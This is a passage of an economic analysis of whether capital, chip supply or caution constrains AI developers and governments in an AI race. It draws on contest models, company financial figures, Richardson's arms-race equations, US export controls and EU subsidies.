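With five developers, a prize of 100 and g = 0.5, each developer spends 32. The total of 160 exceeds the prize, but the developers recover half of it, so their net cost is the usual 80. Each developer still needs the full 32 up front, so productive spending makes a budget limit more likely to bind.

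A rival's AI may also destroy some of a developer's existing profits. If each of the five developers stands to lose 50 this way, each competes as if the prize were 150, and together they spend 120. Each ends up 44 worse off on average, but competes anyway because staying out would leave it 50 worse off.

### What models of AI races assume

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, doesn't include spending, so budgets have no separate role. Each team starts with a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1 scores 0.5 and beats a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5, which scores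 0.4, but the chance of disaster is 90%. Each team maximises its average payoff, so risk aversion has no separate role either.

One could think of these teams as having spent all their money, so that they can get ahead only by skimping on safety. A budget limit might therefore redirect competition as well as reduce it, because a developer that can't buy more chips can still cut its testing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, since participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

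*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to compare people with language models. Companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development always earns more in the round, and its only drawback is that the winner risks a setback at the end. That risk grows with the number of unsafe choices the winner has made. Caution could restrain a player in this game, but a shortage of money could not, because the safe choice is the one that costs money. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. This variation is a reason not to give every company in a model of an AI race the same attitude to risk, especially as the least cautious contestants can set the pace.

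In an ordinary contest, a cautious firm can avoid all risk by staying out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), however, AI firms' research creates a common risk of disaster, so a firm that stops still bears the risk its rivals create.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker result, a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though the investment has a negative net present value, meaning it is worth less than it costs. A higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region. The firms' situation is like that of the five developers who lose 44 by competing but would lose 50 by staying out.

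A company with its own cash might finance such an investment, because it suffers if a rival wins. But a new investor with no stake in the company loses nothing by refusing. A developer that depends on outside money may therefore be unable to race on these terms, unless its investors expect higher returns than the model implies.

### Who has the money

Four companies account for much of the spending. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Capital spending means money for long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the equipment in them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the companies' own forecasts for the year:

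| Company | Forecast in January ($ billion) | Forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

These companies built their data centres largely out of profits from advertising, shopping and software. They still earn those profits, but little is left over. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

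The two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have much smaller businesses. Nolan (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's share prospectus, as amended in November, in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is private, so its figures come mostly from leaks, some of which Dina (2026) collects in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, gives OpenAI's computing commitments and the amount Anthropic raised by going public.

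| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Available funds | about $130 billion in early December | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line |
| New money | seeking $20 billion | $81.3 billion from its flotation and $26 billion from a private share sale |
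| Future commitments | about $750 billion by the end of 2029 | $895.4 billion |

The revenues aren't fully comparable, because the two companies account for sales through cloud providers differently. The gap in losses is more informative. OpenAI needs investors to cover its running costs. Anthropic would have made a profit excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching its employees' donations, so it needs investors mainly for its future commitments.

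xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to SpaceX, and part of its computing power goes to a competitor. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists a deal under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $45 billion by May 2029 to use Colossus, the data centres that xAI built. Developers in China also vary in their sources of money. Alibaba and Tencent have large profitable businesses to draw on, while start-ups such as Moonshot rely on investors.

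### How many developers are unconstrained?

With m unconstrained contestants, total spending is at least (m − 1)/m of the prize's value. That minimum is 75% if the four giants are the unconstrained ones, or 50% if Amazon and Microsoft don't count because they build data centres mainly to rent them out.

However, a firm with enough money to compete for a small prize may not have enough for a large one. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the four giants were six equal rivals in a lottery contest, each would want to spend 5/36 of the prize, or about 14%.

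| Prize | Each of six wants to spend | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $139 billion | Nearly all six, from funds they already have or one year's capital spending |
| $5 trillion | $694 billion | The four giants, in three to five years at 2026 rates |
| $20 trillion | $2.8 trillion | None of them in less than about 13 years at 2026 rates |

If the prize were $20 trillion, even Amazon would be short of money, and the floor would disappear. So the more valuable people expect AI to be, the more reason they have to think that capital limits the race.

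Borrowing lowers the floor a little. If the giants pay an extra cost ρ on their last dollar, each wants a share of total spending of 1 − (1 + ρ)D, and the floor becomes

D ≥ (m − 1) / (m(1 + ρ)).

The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reported in October that Meta had offered lenders more than 7% a year, when ten-year US government bonds paid about 5.3%. Over five years the difference adds up to about 9%. Setting ρ to 0.09 lowers the floor for four unconstrained firms from 75% to 69%.

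If rivals spend at least 75% of the prize, a $5 trillion prize means spending of at least $3.75 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four giants will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, for a two-year total of about $1.7 trillion. If they kept spending $1 trillion a year, they would pass $3.75 trillion around the start of 2030. Rivals with no budget limits would spend roughly that much in a race for $5 trillion that lasted until then, but rivals short of money might spend the same in a race for $20 trillion. The level of spending alone therefore can't show whether money is the limit.

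### Signs of a binding limit

Changes in spending are more informative, because a contestant at a hard budget limit will spend any extra dollar it gets, whereas an unconstrained one will save it.

By this test, OpenAI isn't at a hard limit today. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. A company with no money to spare could not have exceeded its forecast by $20 billion. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), its spending also accelerated in the second half of the year, while it was having trouble raising money. It still has enough cash for almost three years at the 2026 rate.

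OpenAI's plans for later years look less secure. In July, it showed investors a forecast of negative free cash flow totalling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If $45 billion of that falls in 2026, its $130 billion would cover a little over half of the rest. Sales could close the gap, but in November they were running at about $50 billion a year, about 20% below what the company had expected.

Anthropic's flotation would make a good test of whether capital limits spending, since it raised a large sum all at once, but it took place only in November. Anthropic had also signed most of its commitments beforehand, perhaps because it expected the money. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, a Chinese report on the amended prospectus, about $70 billion of payments fall due in the year to September 2027, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. The first sum is close to a year's revenue at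 the third-quarter rate. The flotation and the private sale would add roughly $107 billion to Anthropic's existing funds, so the next few years look manageable. But it can't meet the later payments without much more revenue or another round of financing.

Customers are already supplying much of the money. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's computing costs were more than four times as high in the first three quarters of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Serving more customers takes more computing power, so spending would rise with revenue even if a company were not limited by its funds.

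The cost of borrowing is clearer evidence that capital has become scarcer. Besides Meta's 7%, The Straits Times reports rates above 9% for riskier data-centre companies. OpenAI's borrowing is also expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. AI is only part of the reason rates are high, because war and high energy prices have also pushed them up.

Yet borrowing has grown rapidly. The technology sector borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with almost nothing in 2024, and Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* reports $223 billion on a narrower measure, bond sales by the major US technology companies. If lenders had reached a limit, borrowing would have stopped growing. Instead, they are lending more and charging more for it, which is closer to the model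 of costly borrowing than to a fixed budget. In that model, an extra cost of 0.09 per dollar reduces each contestant's spending by about 8%. Even the rate of 9% a year, an extra cost of about 0.2 per dollar over five years, reduces it by only a sixth.

Delays and cancellations are harder to interpret. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers, is more worrying. It has $125 billion of debt, its cash is shrinking every quarter, and a huge project in New Mexico may run late, though that doesn't prove that lack of money is the cause. OpenAI reduced its planned funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported in early November that OpenAI had raised part of roughly that amount, and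 a month later the company was still giving investors more time.

A shortage of capital may also affect a developer's suppliers before it affects the developer. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter, depend on conditions such as its partners obtaining finance, sites being ready and regulators giving approval. Anthropic warned that if financing tightens, some of this capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more. Meta has likewise moved some of its costs to others, putting up only 20% of the $41 billion for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that it will then rent.

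### When chips are the limit

The supply of computing power may also limit developers more than the supply of capital does. Suppose five developers compete for a prize of 100, and suppliers can deliver only 50 units of computing power, whatever the price. If each developer has a budget of 10, they bid the price up to 1 and get 10 units each. If investors then give them all ample funds, each spends 16, as in the ordinary lottery contest, and the price rises to 1.6. Total spending rises from 50 to 80, but each developer still gets 10 units, and the extra 30 goes to the suppliers.

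A single developer still gains from having more money, though. If only one of the five developers increases its budget from 10 to 20, the price rises to 1.2. That developer gets 16.7 units and each of the others gets 8.3. So every developer can truthfully complain that it needs more money, even when giving all of them more would add nothing to the total effort.

In practice, suppliers can expand, at least slowly. If a 10% higher price increases the supply of computing power by about 5%, raising total spending from 50 to 80 increases the price by 37% and the quantity by 17%. Supply probably responds more over several years, because high prices pay for new chip factories and power stations.

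The evidence on whether chips are scarce is mixed. Anthropic said that computing power bought on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals, and the short-term contracts added $5 billion to its costs in the third quarter. That price difference is what one would expect if chips were scarce and developers were bidding against one another, and Microsoft's late deliveries are also consistent with scarcity. But in early December The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rental rates keep falling, extra capital will again buy mostly effort, and a shortage of capital will again reduce effort.

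In the meantime, a cap on developers' funds might cut chip makers' profits more than it slows research. Some of the apparent dissipation is just a transfer from AI investors to the owners of chip companies.

### Are the owners cautious?

Large public companies belong mostly to diversified investors, who have little reason to want any one company to be cautious. Some also own shares in rival companies, which could make them want less competition. The Financial Times spoke to an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft, a long-standing backer of OpenAI, took part in Anthropic's private share sale. But these are minority investors, who may have little say over spending.

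Founders have more control and more at stake. Suppose many identical founders, each with $200 billion and logarithmic utility, compete for a $5 trillion prize. If each owned a whole company and paid all its costs, they would together spend 13% of the prize. If each owned a tenth of a company and chose its spending, the total would be 50%, because outside shareholders would bear nine-tenths of every loss. Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta, where he controls a majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock.

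These percentages assume that founders care only about money. Many probably also want to be first, as did the people in Sheremeta's experiment who paid to compete for a prize of zero. A founder who dislikes large gambles is also unlikely to have chosen to run one of these companies.

The companies' behaviour also suggests little caution. The four companies let their combined free cash flow fall by 70% in a year and still plan to spend more in 2027. Asked about the cost, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said, "We can fund this plan," and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

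Lenders have the most reason to be careful. They get the same interest whether a borrower leads the race or merely survives, so they share in the losses from a bold strategy but not in the gains. As debt pays for more of the spending, lenders' attitude to risk will matter more than the owners'.

### How much of the prize are they spending?

For AI, the dissipation ratio D could be almost anything:

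| What counts as spending | Amount ($ billion) | D if V is $1 trillion | D if V is $5 trillion | D if V is $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| One-fifth of the giants' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 | 346 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The giants' capital spending in 2026 | 730 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The giants' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 | 1,730 | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
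| Future commitments of Google's parent company, Anthropic and OpenAI | 2,720 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. The assumed size of the prize accounts for a factor of 20, and the rest comes from which spending is counted. OpenAI's cash burn excludes everyone else's spending and the part of OpenAI's spending that its revenue covers. The giants' capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The second row assumes that ordinary business would pay for four-fifths of that capital spending, but this share is a guess.

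Adding up the commitments counts some of the money twice. For example, Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, and Amazon will spend part of that on its data centres. Google also supplies Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's commitments will cover Google's costs. The commitments also run for different periods, and a dollar due in 2035 is worth less than one due now.

Share prices offer another way to estimate D. In the contest model, the contestants' average profits add up to the prize minus what they spend. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in the funding round it is trying to close. They evidently expect the two companies to have a lot left after costs, which would be impossible under full dissipation. If the companies never spent more on the race than their commitments of about $1.65 trillion,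 their combined winnings would have to be worth $4.4 trillion to justify these valuations, and D for the pair would be about 0.37. This estimate assumes investors are right, but two told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to go public at a lower valuation.

### How much of a brake?

One reason to doubt that limited capital greatly slows AI spending is that several competitors are rich. If OpenAI ran short, Google and Meta could still spend, and the chips OpenAI could no longer afford would be cheaper for everyone else. In a lottery contest among five equal players, if one has to cut its spending, the other four replace most of it. Money has also kept arriving on an unusual scale, from customers as well as investors, and a lack of capital can't easily explain the pace of a developer that has just raised more than $100 billion.

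The argument that capital does limit developers is that further increases in spending would depend on outside funding. If the four giants raise their capital spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion, they will need another $270 billion a year, and their free cash flow is only $62 billion. Unless their businesses generate much more cash, they will have to raise over $200 billion of the increase from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to use debt markets, so all these companies would be seeking money from the same lenders at the same time.

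Current evidence suggests that the supply of capital only weakly limits AI developers' spending in 2026. Capital has become more expensive, but the largest developers can still raise it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have enough for the next year or two. It could limit spending strongly later in the decade, when far larger payments fall due.

That could happen suddenly, because a loss of confidence would affect every borrower. In September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that markets could fall more sharply if worries about AI's progress or adoption hurt expected earnings. Rivals can make up for one developer's cuts when only that developer runs short of money, but they could not do so if they all ran short at once.

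## Do budgets, chips or caution limit states?

Governments can raise far more money than any AI developer because they can tax, but their AI plans are small so far. The US military's request for 2027 includes $46 billion for computing infrastructure, according to the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The request also includes $2.9 billion for other AI projects. Congress hasn't approved this money. Civilian agencies spend only a few billion dollars a year on AI research.

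The European Union opened bidding in July 2026 for up to seven large computing centres, known as AI gigafactories. The plan is worth about €30 billion, but DW (2026) reports that only €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, and the rest from private investors. Stan (2026) reports that about €1 billion has been committed so far, in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

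China publishes no total for its public AI spending. It launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan in 2025, but local governments and state-owned companies also invest. Bank of America analysts estimated that government AI investment would total about 400 billion yuan that year, or roughly 0.3% of national income.

| Spending | Amount | Share of one year's national income |
|---|---|---|
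| US military AI request for 2027 | $48.9 billion | 0.15% |
| US regular military budget for 2027 (Senate bill) | $1,073 billion | 3.2% |
| NASA's budget in 1966, at the peak of the Apollo programme | $5.9 billion | about 0.7% |
| China's national AI fund, in total | 60 billion yuan | 0.04% |
| China's official military budget, 2025 | 1.78 trillion yuan | 1.3% |
| EU gigafactories, public money over several years | €10 billion | 0.05% |
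| EU gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion | 0.16% |
| EU members' military spending, 2025 | about €380 billion | about 2% |

An American AI programme on the scale of Apollo would cost about $230 billion a year, nearly five times the military's AI budget request. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's combined capital spending is already three times the cost of such a programme. Meta alone will spend several times as much in 2026 as Europe hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories.

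### A limit that politicians can move

A state's budget limit is mostly political. The United States spent more than a third of its national income on the military late in the Second World War, and more than 5% for most of the Cold War. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the share at 3.22% under its bill. Raising it to 5%, the level President Trump has urged NATO allies to reach, would add about $590 billion a year to military spending, twelve times the AI request.

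Getting the votes is harder. The administration put its AI and drone money in a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By August, none of the committees' bills had funded any of it (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

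Funding for one Pentagon office shows how much politics affects military spending. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the military wanted to raise funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. The House Appropriations Committee offered $1 billion. The Senate's bill adds $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, while giving $40.6 billion to new multiyear contracts for munitions. The Senate's $3 billion is still thirteen times the current year's funding, so Congress slowed the programme's growth without stopping it.

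The country wasn't running out of money either. McDougal calculates that the regular budget would still rise by about $242 billion without the extra package. Congress had other priorities, and so did the military, which was fighting a war with Iran. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the armed forces buy most of their AI software from the same accounts that fund training and maintenance, and that the war has drained those accounts. Lackey has an interest in the matter, as an employee of a company that sells such software, but it is plausible that these needs compete for funds.

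Priorities can also change in AI's favour. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation package failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The administration's budget proposed a large increase in military spending and a 10% cut to other programmes (Erickson and Jones, 2026, *Trump’s budget proposes massive defense spending with 10% cut to other programs*).

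Such trade-offs get harder with each dollar, because a government can cut its least popular programmes first. Suppose two states compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and spending x has a political cost of x + 0.02x². Each then spends 15.5, compared with 25 if the cost were just x. If the prize quadruples, each raises its spending to 39, whereas a state with a fixed limit of 15.5 would stay there. A political limit can therefore hold while leaders think the stakes are modest, but fail if something alarms them.

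Officials can also receive money faster than they can use it. Congress gave the military about $152 billion in one-off funding in July 2025, and the Senate committee complains that almost a year later the department had committed only half of such funding to contracts.

### Richardson's arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson included the burden of cost in a model of arms races that he developed in the 1930s. In his model, a state arms because its rival is armed and because of old grievances. It cuts back because of what he called fatigue, which grows with its own spending. If x and y are two states' yearly military spending, then

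yearly change in x = d₁y − f₁x + g₁

yearly change in y = d₂x − f₂y + g₂.

Here d is how strongly a state reacts to each dollar its rival spends, f is fatigue and g is grievance. These states don't work out their best response. Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives

x = (f₂g₁ + d₁g₂) / (f₁f₂ − d₁d₂),

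and the same for y with the subscripts swapped. But the states reach this balance only if their reactions to each other die down. Suppose x rises by 1. The rival eventually responds by raising y by d₂/f₂, and that leads the first state to add (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂). If this product is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last. The race is therefore stable when

f₁f₂ > d₁d₂.

The exact solution gives the same condition. Any gap between actual spending and the balance grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(st), where t is time in years and s satisfies (s + f₁)(s + f₂) = d₁d₂. Both solutions for s are negative, so the gap shrinks, exactly when f₁f₂ is greater than d₁d₂.

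For example, suppose each state adds 20 cents a year for every dollar its rival spends (d = 0.2), and grievances add another $10 billion a year. The outcome depends on fatigue:

| Fatigue of first state | Fatigue of second state | First state settles at ($ billion a year) | Second state settles at ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 700 | 1,000 |
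| 0.15 | 0.15 | never | never |

A small fall in fatigue, from 0.3 to 0.25, doubles spending. If one state has high fatigue, spending can stabilize even when its rival has very low fatigue, though at a very high level. If both states have fatigue of 0.15 and start at $100 billion each, they pass $290 billion within ten years and their spending keeps accelerating.

AI spending may cause less fatigue than spending on weapons, because data centres can earn money. If half the spending paid for itself and fatigue fell by half as a result, two states that would otherwise settle at $100 billion would have no stable level of spending. Economic growth has a similar effect. The Senate committee describes its budget as the largest ever in real terms for regular military spending, yet it takes a smaller share of national income than the Cold War average.

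However, states in Richardson's model always arm more when a rival does. In the lottery contest, a state that is behind spends less when its rival pulls further ahead. Richardson's model therefore suits evenly matched rivals better than a race with a clear leader.

### Did the burden of cost slow real arms races?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. Between 1909 and 1913, the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary grew faster as the total rose, the way it would in an unstable race. The fit was close, but he had only a few yearly figures, and many other models would fit a rise over so few years.

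In the naval race of the same period, cost did affect Germany. Its central government had little power to tax, and a dispute over how to pay for rearmament helped bring down the chancellor in 1909. By 1913 Germany was giving priority to its army and had fallen well behind Britain at sea. But its total military spending was still rising, so budget limits mostly affected how it divided the money between the army and navy.

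Cost was also a major reason Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in 1922. This is better evidence that cost can restrain spending, although the countries needed a treaty to hold back. The treaty let each country save money knowing that its rivals would do the same.

The Soviet Union is the most debated case. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet military took around 15% of national income in the 1980s, several times the share in most Western countries. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops, partly to free resources for the civilian economy. Some historians attribute the cut more to his ideas about security than to the economy, and earlier Soviet leaders had sustained heavy military spending for decades. North Korea, which is much poorer, has built nuclear weapons while spending a similar or larger share of its income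 on the military.

These cases suggest that fatigue does restrain states, but slowly. It seems to do so mainly when a state's leaders change or when rivals agree to stop together. Current AI budgets are a fraction of 1% of national income, far below the level at which any of these countries slowed down.

### When one state limits another's chips

A state may have plenty of money but still be unable to buy what it needs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. A new American rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close that route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says remote access should not let anyone get round the existing restrictions.

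According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Each European gigafactory would have at least 100,000 chips, so the threshold is low by current standards. Linked data centres count as one. Those that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

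The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Moonshot may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage, but its expectation is consistent with a limit that actually constrains it.

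The effect on spending depends on whether the controls fix how much computing power China can get or only make it more expensive. China can still buy or make less advanced chips, and may smuggle some. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and controls affect one of them:

| Effect of the controls | Limited side spends | Limited side's effort | Other side spends | Other side's chance of winning |
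|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Cap its effort at 10 | 10 | 10 | 21.6 | 68% |
| Double the cost of each unit of effort | 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 67% |
| Quadruple the cost | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

If controls double the cost of effort, the limited side spends almost as much money as before but gets less than half as much effort. China's AI spending is therefore a poor guide to whether the controls work.

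The unconstrained side spends less in all these cases. A contestant that is ahead does best to cut its spending when its only rival does. If the American and Chinese governments were the only contestants, controls on China would lower spending on both sides.

But the United States competes through several firms, which also compete with one another. In the earlier example of five equal contestants, limiting one led the other four to spend more. If those four are American developers and the fifth is Chinese, controls raise American spending from 64 to 71.6, although total spending still falls.

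That example seems closer to the present race, because private firms do most of the American spending. Chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent may also become available to these firms, perhaps at a lower price. So export controls will probably not reduce American developers' spending, though they should reduce the two countries' combined effort.

That conclusion could be wrong if controls make China spend much more on its own chip industry. That effort would be partly a separate contest with its own costs, and if it succeeded, the controls would no longer limit China. An American government that expected this might also hurry to use its lead while it lasted. The lottery contest has no such deadline, so it leaves out this reason to spend more. Che and Gale's finding that a cap can raise total spending doesn't show whether chip controls would do so, because their cap applies to both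 rivals.

### Would caution restrain a state?

Risk aversion lowers spending when many contestants spend money to win money. By contrast, winning a contest for security makes a state safer without necessarily making it richer, and the state pays for its effort whether it wins or loses.

Suppose a state has wealth w, spends x and has a chance p of winning. Its average payoff is

p × B + u(w − x),

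where B is the value of winning. With n equal states in a lottery contest, an extra dollar raises a state's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). Let u be the logarithm of wealth, so that the extra dollar costs 1/(w − x). The state stops when

(n − 1)B / (n²x) = 1 / (w − x).

Writing k for (n − 1)B/n² turns this into k(w − x) = x, so each state spends

x = [k / (1 + k)] × w.

A small k leads to little spending, but the share approaches 100% as the stakes grow. One way to picture B is to ask what share of its wealth a state would give up to turn a certain loss into a certain win.

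| Share of wealth a state would give up to win | It spends against one equal rival | It spends against four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 54% | 42% |

This utility function implies risk aversion over money, but the state faces no gamble over money here because it ends up with w − x in either case. The curve in u only makes each extra dollar more painful to give up, so it works like a soft budget limit. This limit has little effect when the stakes are small. At a stake of 10%, a state spends 2.57% of its wealth, compared with 2.63% if every dollar were as painful to give up as the first. At a stake of 90%, it spends 37% instead of 58%, which is a much larger reduction, but spending is still enormous.

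There are other reasons to doubt that caution would hold states back. Leaders spend taxpayers' money and may fear being blamed for falling behind more than for a high budget. Spending nothing is also risky if a rival's lead could threaten the country. A loss-averse government that treats its present security as the baseline would see a rival's victory as a loss, and might spend more to prevent it.

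But it isn't clear that governments believe the stakes are so high. If we treat a year's national income as a state's wealth, the US military's AI funding request is what we'd expect from a state willing to give up only about 0.6% of that income to win against one equal rival. For its whole regular military budget, the figure would be about 12%. Officials may take an AI race less seriously than their talk suggests. But they may also see little need for public money when private firms already spend so much, so these figures are weak evidence of how high they think the stakes are.

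Caution could matter more if governments feared that the race itself would cause a disaster. Suppose two states would each give up 90% of their wealth to win. Each 1% of its wealth that either state spends adds half a percentage point to the chance of an AI disaster, which would hurt both as much as losing the race. Each then spends 23% of its wealth, instead of the 37% it would spend if it ignored this risk. This lowers the chance of disaster by more than a third, but it is still about 23%, because each state considers only the harm to itself and can't stop its rival from spending.

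These numbers are illustrative, and real leaders would disagree about all of them, but the example shows that caution about money differs from caution about AI. A government that is very careful with its budget could still accept a dangerous race, and one that fears disaster might spend heavily on safety. Fear of the technology seems more likely than dislike of financial risk to restrain states, especially if rivals share that fear and can check that the others are holding back.

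### When states pay for firms

A government can also speed up a race by making it easier for firms to raise money, even if it runs no AI projects itself. The EU plans to act as an "anchor customer" for the gigafactories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Public bodies will agree to buy computing time, so investors know the centres will have at least one large client. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, lists eighteen member states that have signed up to buy jointly.

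Such a purchase has the same effect as ordinary sales in the earlier model of AI developers, because a firm gets some of its money back whether or not it wins the race. Suppose five developers compete for a prize of 100, and a government pays a third of their costs in return for computing time. Their total spending rises from 80 to 120. The government pays the extra 40, and the firms still pay 80.

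In that example, each public dollar adds only one dollar of spending, because the firms already had all the money they wanted. The EU hopes to draw in two private euros for each public one. That is possible if investors have held back because they doubt there will be enough customers. But if the problem is that Europe has few developers able to use so many chips, the private money may not arrive.

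Loans can stretch a public budget further. The US military's 2027 request includes $20 billion to cover the expected cost of lending through its Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend $200 billion. Each budgeted dollar could support up to ten dollars of loans. The money is for defence industries and critical technologies, so AI would get only part of it. The request also includes $1 billion for an investment fund that could buy stakes in AI hardware companies.

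Costly borrowing limits how much a firm spends, and cheap public loans remove that limit. A guarantee that covers the losers' debts would be more dangerous, because lenders would have little reason to refuse a bad loan. In the earlier example where losers default, five contestants together spent more than twice the value of the prize.

State support therefore weakens the argument that a shortage of private capital will eventually slow AI firms. If investors lost confidence, a government that saw AI as vital to its security might replace some of their money. But it would face the same budget fights over that money as over its own projects. The American loan subsidy is part of the $350 billion package that has stalled in Congress, and most of the EU's public money depends on a budget that doesn't begin until 2028.
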